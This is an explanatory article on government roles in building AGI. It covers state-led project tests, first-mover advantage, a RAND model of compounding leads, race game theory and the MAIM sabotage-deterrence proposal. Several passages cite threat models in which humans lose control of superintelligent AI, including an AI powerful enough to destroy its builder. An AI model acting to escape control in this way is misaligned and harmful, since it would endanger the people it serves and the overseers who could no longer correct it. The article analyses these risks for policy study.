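# Should governments lead, follow or stay out of the race to build AGI, and who should manage the effort?

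## What does it mean for a government to lead, follow or stay out?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. People disagree about exactly what would qualify, but a handful of private companies are trying to build it, and governments have to decide what role to play. A government can leave the companies alone, steer them, fund them, buy shares in them, take over the work, or build AGI with other countries. Much of the debate about these options comes from the United States, where most of the leading companies are.

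The term AGI goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and can do essentially any job that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and proposes a way to measure how close AI has come. The method would compare a system's scores on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system in the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. The available tests still have large gaps for several faculties, including attention and learning.

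Other researchers define AGI differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Pavel, Ke and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND set a higher standard in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), where AGI must be able to perform any intellectual task humans can. A model with uneven abilities could meet the lower standard well before the higher one, so a law or treaty that took effect "when AGI arrives" would have to define the term.

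Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that explicitly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Such little state involvement in an effort like this is historically unusual. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts the very light government oversight of AI at the time with the state's role in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. One consequence, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is that commercial incentives will influence which abilities companies develop and where those abilities spread, both of which affect national security.

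Governments care about AGI because it could change how much power they have and because it could be dangerous. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) lists ways it could shift the balance of power between the United States and China, including faster economic growth, new military capabilities, influence over the world's information, political upheaval, and large-scale loss of control over the AI itself. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of the more pessimistic groups in the field, regard loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default result if anyone soon builds AI that far surpasses people. Even much milder forecasts would give a government reason to want a say in how AGI is developed.

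### Two meanings of "leading"

"Lead" can mean two things. Government officials, rather than companies, may direct AGI development at home, or the country may be ahead of its rivals. Either can be true without the other.

| | Ahead of rivals | Behind rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **The state directs development** | United States, atomic bomb (first test 1945) | Soviet Union, atomic bomb (first test 1949) |
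| **The state does not direct development** | United States, frontier AI in 2026 | Most other countries with private AI companies in 2026 |

The American and Soviet atomic bombs both came out of state projects, four years apart, so state direction alone can't explain which came first. In AI, state direction might even shrink the United States' lead if it meant moving AGI development into a government laboratory. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, ran a forecasting workshop for its report *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, and four of the eleven participants pointed out that government laboratories are far behind industry in computing power and especially in talent.

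Pavel and colleagues build a similar grid for their scenarios of a world after AGI. One axis is how centralized development is, and the other is which country gains. The United States comes out stronger in one centralized scenario and one decentralized scenario, and so do its adversaries. The researchers chose scenarios by the size of their consequences, not their likelihood, so the grid shows only that each combination is conceivable. Development could also be highly centralized without being state-led, if one company dominated and no government was in charge.

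"Following" describes a country's position relative to its rivals. A country follows when it lets others set the pace and responds to what they do, whether by watching, catching up, deterring them or adopting what they have built. Even a country that would rather be first may want a plan for this. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go further and argue that the United States should make avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI its first priority, whatever course the technology takes. "Staying out" describes the government's role at home, so a government can stay out while its country leads, or run the whole effort while its country follows.

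The country that builds AGI first won't necessarily be the one that benefits. In CNAS's view, AGI would bring a country wealth or influence only if the country could apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that could prove unworkable.

### The range of involvement

The options run roughly in order of rising government control.

1. Staying out: the government leaves AGI to companies, under the laws that bind any business, as the United States largely did up to 2025.
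2. Guidance: the government influences private developers through rules, testing, pressure or orders, and owns nothing. A US export-control order led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.
3. Sponsorship: the government gives developers money, computing power, data or purchase contracts, much as the United States ordered COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 before regulators had approved them.
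4. Part ownership: the government holds shares in the companies, an idea President Trump was exploring for American AI firms in June 2026, according to Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*.
5. Contract or consortium under government direction: officials decide whether the work goes ahead and outside laboratories do it. The IAPS report gives Lockheed Martin's fighter jets as an example of a single contractor, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as an example of a consortium.
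6. Nationalization: the state takes a company, or its AI project, into its own ownership and control, as Britain did with its coal mines in 1947.
7. Government laboratory: the state does the work from beginning to end in a laboratory of its own, such as the Naval Research Laboratory, which the US Navy both owns and operates.
8. Multinational project: several governments pool their money and plan together, as at the European particle physics laboratory CERN, whose experiments *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) credits to central planning and pooled investment.

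This order is approximate. An instruction to shut down a model can constrain a company more than government ownership of a tenth of its shares. A multinational project reduces each member government's control, even if it gives governments as a group more. It can also include companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and American companies, with the companies profiting from the result. Part of its argument is that cost, legal challenges and weak state capacity make a fully state-run project very unlikely. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes international ownership instead, where companies build AGI within a framework that a government sets and investors from many countries hold the shares.

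A government can also gain control over AI companies without taking ownership of them, which people in the field call soft nationalization. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a new Manhattan Project is too simple a model for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. A government could, for example, monopolize the computing power needed for frontier training. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* treats this as a de facto ban on training outside the government's project, without the need to nationalize any company. At the mild end, the forum post *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* imagines a couple of officials visiting each laboratory and asking to follow its progress, probably mentioning the legal consequences of refusing.

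People have argued for nearly every point on this range. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Adam Thierer wants the state to stay out. In his R Street Institute commentary, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he places today's calls for control among many similar demands made about earlier technologies. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in May 2026 for nationalizing parts of the AI industry, and Khanna (2026) replied in *Who should own AI?* that the state would do better as a referee.

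### When is a project state-led?

Words like "partnership" and "contract" can cover very different arrangements, so it helps to have a test. The IAPS researchers use one with two parts. A project is government-led only if the government

- decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and
- acquires the final model, and so decides how, or whether, to deploy it.

To lead, officials don't have to choose the training data or manage the daily work. They only need formal authority to start and stop development. The company may keep a copy of the model, provided the government can deploy its own copy as it sees fit. The researchers require government control over both development and deployment because AI can cause harm at either stage.

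They try the test on two borderline cases. In the first, the White House gets a daily report on a leading company's training run and can stop the run if the president is worried about safety or security. The president never steps in, and the company trains and deploys its model. This is not a state-led project, because the government never acquires the model. In the second, the government has no part in the training, but a law requires any company whose model has certain characteristics, such as military importance, to hand over a copy. This is not a state-led project either, because the government had no say in the model's development.

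The researchers add that the two measures combined could qualify as a state-led AGI project, even if nobody had proposed one. Neither measure affects who owns a company, and a legislature might well pass each as ordinary oversight. It is not quite clear, though, how much authority over the start of training a government needs for a project to qualify. A power to halt training over safety or security is narrower than a power to decide whether it starts at all, yet the researchers fault the White House case only for the missing model.

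The test excludes nearly all regulation and subsidy, and also minority shareholdings unless the shares carry unusual rights. The June 2026 order against Anthropic clearly fails it, because the order restricted access to models that already existed. Even a government that seized a company the day after it finished an AGI would fail, because the company had made the decisions about development. The researchers wanted a yes-or-no question that forecasters could assign a probability to (the workshop's average was 34% for the first American system able to speed up AI research tenfold). The drawback is that a closely supervised company and an unsupervised one both count as "no".

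### How to compare the options

The most important criteria are speed, security against theft, safety, concentration of power, legitimacy, cost, and the effect on rivals. They are hard to separate. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a tentative note from a research group, compares one project with many on several of these criteria.

Pooling all Western computing power in one project should speed up development, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down. China might also speed up in response, or try to hold the project back. Speed can make caution easier, because a country with a long lead has time to pause when the systems become dangerous. Theft would erase much of that lead, since anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the model. One project would probably be harder to steal from than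 several, but it would also be a more valuable target, and Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks.

Safety means both keeping control of the AI and keeping it away from people who would misuse it. Competition tempts developers to cut corners, although it also gives them reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research. The temptation to cut corners is harder to regulate between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and would encourage secrecy that hinders public debate. Public debate matters partly for legitimacy, meaning whether citizens and other countries accept the right of those in charge to decide. A single project also risks concentrating power, because it would have no competitors with the expertise to expose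 its abuses and would be closer to the government than any one of several companies would be.

Both the cost of building AGI and who pays for it matter. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) sorts possible futures by who pays to train the models. One participant in the IAPS workshop doubted that the US government would want to spend enough to compete with frontier companies.

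No option does well on everything. Barnett and Scher rate a US national project as low-risk for misuse but high-risk for war and for locking in a bad political order. They rate light-touch government as high-risk for misuse and medium-risk for war and lock-in. They give both options a high risk of losing control of the AI. These ratings are judgments, and other people would rate the options differently. Forethought asks whether a better chance of the United States beating China to AGI is worth a higher risk of the United States sliding into dictatorship, and finds the trade-off "really hard".

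## Must a country that wants AGI for its defence get there first?

A country that wants AGI for its defence probably doesn't need to get there first if it has nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and can adopt AGI soon after a rival builds it. That could change if AI speeds up its own development so much that followers can't catch up.

President Trump takes the opposite view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The argument for being first needs four premises.

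1. AGI gives a country a decisive advantage over countries that lack it.
2. The advantage lasts.
3. A rival with that advantage would abuse it.
4. A country that is behind has no adequate defence.

If any of these is false, a country can survive coming second, though its rival may still have a first-mover advantage. This advantage is what the first country to reach AGI gains over one that reaches or adopts it later.

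### Would the advantage be decisive?

People who argue that a country must build AGI first for its defence often shift from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that AGI might help a country mainly by spreading through its economy, which doesn't require the country to have built it first.

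In their view, even superintelligence would be decisive only under two conditions. Military power would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement. The new capabilities would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country isn't at an attacker's mercy as long as it can credibly threaten to destroy a few of the attacker's cities.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, in a paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. A disarming attack would have to work the first time, since nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect control systems from networks and find other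 ways to deliver warheads. Fearon concludes that even if AGI gave a country an enormous economic and conventional military lead, that country couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed one. He worries more about small groups using AGI to make weapons of mass destruction, a danger that the first country to reach AGI would face too.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes some analysts who are less confident, because they fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence impenetrable. Fearon's argument seems stronger for now, because a few surviving weapons are enough for the defender, so the attacker needs near-perfect success. But it offers little to a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. It also concerns invasion and annihilation, and a country could lose a great deal to economic pressure or cyberattacks instead.

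Leaders' beliefs also matter. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, observes that a government might attack a rival's AGI project because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

### How long would a lead last?

In late 2026 the best AI models were months ahead of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index of capability. Open-weight models can be dangerous despite this lag. In October a report in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collection described how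 the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

The figures depend on the date and the test. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored 55 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Tests with public questions may make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones.

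These are also imperfect measures of one country's lead over another. They compare open models with closed ones, and Ergo, an American model, was further behind than Kimi. They cover only released models, so a company that kept its best system for its own research would have a longer lead than the scores suggest. Test scores also don't measure how many chips a country has or how widely its firms and armed forces use AI. The gaps do show that, under the conditions of 2026, followers could reach a given level of ability within months, and that anyone could then download their models.

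A three-month lead would be a bigger advantage if AI sped up AI research. Suppose that progress in AI software is equivalent to doubling computing power every six months. Three months is then half a doubling, so the leader has about 1.4 times the follower's effective computing power. If automated research quadrupled the pace, three months would cover two doublings, and the leader would have four times as much. The follower might get the same boost three months later, but the leader might have pulled further ahead by then.

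*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), tries to work out when a temporary lead would keep growing. In the past, leads have mostly shrunk. An accompanying essay with the same title gives two examples: Britain lost its monopoly in machinery, and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors. But the essay adds that a follower could build models as capable as the leader's and still fall behind economically.

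Sytsma's model follows two economies and the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how much they use it, and how much hardware they have. In the simplest case, with plenty of hardware and after any initial head start has faded, two equations describe what happens:

- change in the quality gap = λₓ × quality gap + β × use gap
- change in the use gap = ρ × quality gap + λ_z × use gap

If the λs are negative, each gap would shrink on its own as the follower copies and catches up. A λ of −0.14 a year halves a gap in about five years. The other two terms counteract this, because wide use of AI gives developers data and experience that improve it (β), and better AI gets more use (ρ). The lead grows if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. With both λs at −0.2, λₓλ_z is 0.04, so the lead fades if β and ρ are each 0.1 (βρ = 0.01) and compounds if they are each 0.9, as in one of Sytsma's examples (βρ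 = 0.81).

A lead can reinforce itself in two other ways. If better AI directly helps to build still better AI, λₓ may be positive, in which case the quality gap grows on its own. Or the leader may spend its extra income on chips and data centres, use more AI, and learn from that use. A hardware shortage doesn't necessarily help the follower then, because the richer country can expand its supply faster.

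Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations in which one country had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months over another. The countries converged in roughly a fifth of them. In just over half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs included AI that speeds up its own improvement. The length of the head start hardly affected whether the countries converged, but it affected how far apart they ended up. When investment responded quickly, the gap reached 100-fold in 46% of runs with a 3-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month head start.

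So a short lead isn't necessarily harmless. But these percentages aren't real-world probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the runs assumed self-reinforcing technology from the start. His head starts also include advantages in hardware and use, so a three-month head start in the model isn't the same as Kimi's three-month lag. The model further assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it. It is useful for showing the conditions under which a lead grows, and the most important unknown among them is how far AI accelerates its own development.

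### Would a rival abuse its lead, and could a follower resist?

Sytsma leaves open whether an economic advantage, even a vast one, would lead to political or military dominance. That depends on institutions, deterrence and whether the leading government chooses to use its advantage to dominate others.

Rival governments can't safely assume each other's good intentions, though. Katzke and Futerman say they would prefer a world dominated by a democratic United States to one dominated by China or Russia. They also note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A planner in Beijing could read that and conclude that China must build AGI first.

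Winning wouldn't protect a democracy from abuse by its own leaders either. Whoever controlled an AI able to defeat foreign armies would have a similar advantage over everyone at home, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman add that the speed and secrecy of a race would increase this danger.

A follower's prospects depend on why it is behind. Sytsma simulated a follower that acts once the leader's income is five times its own. The most forceful policy restricted the leader's access to advanced computing and slowed its construction of new infrastructure. When AI wasn't accelerating its own progress, this policy prevented a 100-fold gap within 20 years in 93% of cases. When AI was accelerating its own progress, the policy worked in only 12% of cases, or about 25% if the follower acted early. A country five times poorer than its rival might struggle to impose such restrictions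 at all, so even the 93% result applies only to a follower that controls something the leader needs.

A country behind in AI has other defences besides economic catch-up. It may still have a nuclear deterrent. It could also threaten to sabotage a rival's project, or make its own AI industry hard to disrupt, as Frelinger and Mueller propose. The premise that a country can't defend itself without leading in AI is therefore too strong for a nuclear power, at least unless AI brings a very sudden jump in military capability.

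### The race as a game

Two countries might both race even if both would be better off going slowly. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND report, show when this happens. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. The result depends on four quantities:

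- A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first, including what it gains by using it.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which adopts AGI later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still beats one that accelerates. It is less than one half. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost to each country if either one accelerates, from dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

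One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay at baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose first that the rival accelerates. The country bears the cost c whatever it does, so c drops out of the comparison. Accelerating is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive whenever being first is worth more than being second.

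If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating raises the country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x. The prize for winning is A − B, but now the country brings the cost c on itself. It gains from accelerating only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this holds, accelerating is the dominant choice, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate and each ends up worse off by c than if both had stayed at baseline. When c is larger than the left-hand side, the countries instead face a coordination problem, in which each would do whatever it expected the other to do.

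If A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.25 and c = 10, the left-hand side is 0.25 × 80 = 20, which is twice c. If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating yields 70 and holding back yields 60. If the rival accelerates, accelerating yields 50 and holding back yields 30. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both held back.

If B rises to 70, so that the second country does fairly well, the left-hand side falls to 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, less than the cost of 10. A country whose rival stays at baseline then gets 85 by doing the same and only 82.5 by accelerating. With the other numbers unchanged, a country no longer gains by accelerating alone once B is above 60. A country that expected the winner to dominate it would put B far below 20, perhaps below zero, and would have a much stronger reason to race.

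But coming second has to become better for both countries. If B rises to 70 for the United States but stays at 20 for China, China still accelerates whatever the United States does, and the United States then does better by accelerating too (75 against 67.5). A country can lose less by following if it makes itself more secure, but it can't end the race alone unless following becomes at least as good as leading. Abraham and colleagues accept that following might be at least as good, since a follower can learn from the first country's work. If B were greater than A, baseline would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

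People also disagree about c. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Sarah Kreps sees more danger in a long period before AGI when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks a faster and more open race could reduce miscalculation. c is large if Brundage is right, which gives countries a reason to cooperate, and small if Kreps is right, which leaves them less to gain from restraint. But Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, and a government that expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage has strong reasons to keep its progress secret.

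#### Choosing again and again

Countries can change pace as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also study a version with repeated rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI doesn't arrive. The countries then collect smaller returns from the AI they already have. Each gets C if both stayed at baseline and D if both accelerated, while a country that accelerated alone gets F. If each country picks a pace and keeps to it, both will stay at baseline when

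((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The part in square brackets is the net gain from breaking away in the one-round game, which was 10 in the first example. Staying at baseline must earn about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 10 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer. Staying at baseline may not earn more at all, since a country that accelerates could also have better products to sell before AGI arrives.

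The threat of a permanent race can help both countries hold back. Suppose both stay at baseline until one breaks away, after which both accelerate for good. If AGI is unlikely in any given round, restraint can hold as long as C, the steady return from going slowly together, is greater than D, the return from racing together. This works only if each country can see what the other is doing, and the threat is weaker when AGI might arrive before the punishment matters. The model also assumes that pace affects who gets AGI first and how risky it is, but not when it arrives, which is an odd simplification for a model of a race.

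#### Who chooses the pace?

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set national priorities and companies follow them. This makes the game simple enough to solve, but it doesn't fit the United States in 2026, where companies largely set their own pace. The US government couldn't choose "baseline" without some way to slow them down. American companies also compete with one another, so the country could accelerate without a government decision. A company may be more inclined to race than a government, because it collects much of the reward and bears only a small part of c.

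### Does a race for superiority defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs that lead people to favour a race are also reasons not to race. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

If a rival believes an American project will leave it defenceless, it has a reason to attack before the project finishes. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. The United States might hide the project, but the size of the data centres would make that difficult. Or the rival might think it could win, in which case the race is close and nobody has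 time for safety.

A rival could steal an AI's weights, as the Soviet Union stole information from the Manhattan Project. But security good enough to prevent theft would give the rival more reason to attack.

The danger of losing control of the AI also grows under the same assumptions. An AI powerful enough to defeat every army could also destroy the country that built it. If it became that powerful in a sudden leap, its developers would have little time to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should therefore consider loss of control more likely, and more harmful, than someone who doesn't, though they don't estimate how likely it is.

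They conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if q is more than 1/9, so with these numbers a country needs very little trust in its rival to justify restraint.

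The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen, however, which make winning the race alone worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint. If winning alone were worth 9, a country would need to think its rival was more likely than not to be holding back for restraint to make sense. A government confident that it could control superintelligence might well value winning that highly.

The best reply to Katzke and Futerman uses an example of their own. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also regards the two outcomes as equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would then see building as the safer option, even if it agreed with everything Katzke and Futerman say about the danger.

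An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Katzke and Futerman think monitoring could do this. A superintelligence project would need very large data centres, which satellites can see, and inspectors might be able to distinguish such a project from ordinary civilian AI. They acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make monitoring harder.

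In their contribution to Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more doubtful about arms control. Civilian and military AI often look the same, and both are closely tied to the rest of the economy, so thorough inspections would expose military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce technical standards that make military AI recognisable. Katzke and Futerman in effect reply that superintelligence is a special case because nobody uses it yet. That is true of the finished system, but its development may be hard to separate from commercial use when a company trains its next model in the same data centres it uses to serve customers.

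The argument against racing is therefore strongest for a government that expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage, fears losing control of the AI and can check what its rival is doing. It is much weaker if the government cannot check. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to make a related argument that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds the simpler objection that at most one country can win, and that it might not be the United States.

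None of this is an argument against good AI research or wide adoption. As Katzke and Futerman say, a country can try to keep a general lead in technology without racing to build superintelligence.

### What people chose in a simulated crisis

RAND has run exercises in which people had to decide how much being first mattered. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario Two Moonshots. Participants played advisers to the US president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for direct support.

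Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. How strong and lasting they thought the advantage would be also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

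The practical suggestions included public investment, looser energy regulation, and giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Participants also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they meant different things by "AGI".

Six discussions can't predict what a real administration would do. The scenario also assumed a Chinese crash programme, but according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, there is no sign yet that China is bent on racing to superintelligence. The exercises do suggest that advisers looking at the same intelligence could give a president opposite advice, depending on what they already believed about first-mover advantage.

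Participants wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether a new AGI gave its owner a lasting lead. Sytsma suggests it could track how fast countries put AI to use, how much that use improves their models, and how much they invest in hardware.

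## How can a country protect itself without trying to be first?

A country that doesn't want to race can threaten to sabotage a rival's project, make itself hard to attack, get more out of AI than its rival does, or stay close enough behind to catch up. All of these work better if AI improves gradually. If AI takes over its own development and a leader starts to pull away, sabotage is the only option that could hold the leader back, but it is also the most likely to start a war.

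### Threatening sabotage

The best-known plan of this kind is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper predicts that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because sole control of it might let the rival cancel out everyone else's nuclear deterrent. A threatened country would damage the project before it was finished. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying to get sole control. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

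The name MAIM plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. But under MAIM a country strikes first, to stop a project, rather than in retaliation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that deterrence can work even if nobody can prove who carried out a strike, since a government only has to expect its project to fail.

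The attacks would escalate in steps, which gives the other side chances to back down:

1. covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading a training run
2. open cyberattacks
3. physical attacks on data centres
4. wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because frontier AI is vulnerable. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

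Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to make the stand-off less dangerous. Governments would tell each other what might provoke an attack, work towards inspections, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would put fewer civilians at risk.

Their strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists. On competitiveness, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short public version of the argument, urges the United States to design and make more AI chips at home, because it relies on Taiwan for them. Under this plan, the United States would stay strong in AI while making sure that nobody won outright.

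#### Could a government tell when to attack?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments are likely to misjudge each other's progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials in January 2025 with its model R1, which cost much less to develop than American frontier models.

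Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and the United States mistook this for a superintelligence project, the two could go to war over a project that didn't exist. If the United States missed an important new type of model, it might never get another chance to act. Spying also creates a risk of theft, because anyone with enough access to monitor a project may also have enough to steal from it.

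Even with good intelligence on its rivals, a government needs to know what to look for. Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI, as a red line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from MIRI, Barnett and Scher's institute, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern red lines. A rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, other countries must be able to see when it has crossed, and everyone must know where the line is.

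An intelligence recursion does badly on all three. AI can take over research bit by bit, so a rival could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Once the research is fully automated, there may be very little time left to respond. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect to secure them by threatening sabotage. MIRI points out that this is circular if a government needs the inspections to see whether its rival has crossed the line. By contrast, the nuclear attack that Cold War deterrence was meant to prevent is a clear red line. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford, lists this clarity among the reasons mutual assured destruction works.

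Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also say most projections allow months to years between a recursion and superintelligence, which would be plenty of time to act.

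But in the same essay they warn that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage shortly after it automates its research. They need both claims, because a slow recursion makes it less clear that a rival's project is dangerous enough to attack, while a very fast one means the attack comes too late. There may well be a middle range where sabotage is both justified and possible, but nobody knows whether AI development will fall within it.

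#### Would sabotage stop anything?

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. Developers watch training closely, so they would probably notice interference and restore an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. The essay also draws on tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed development but never stopped it.

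Physical attacks have a similar problem of scale. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that threats of such attacks are credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also observe that a country that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, much as it would if it were attacked, so it might as well continue and hope the attack doesn't come. A government could threaten worse punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, but that would raise the risk of a general war.

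Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if the rival carries on, because it makes the riskiest methods less attractive and forces the rival to spend money on protection. If the rival still refuses to negotiate, everyone else learns how determined it is. Hendrycks and Khoja also complain that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring.

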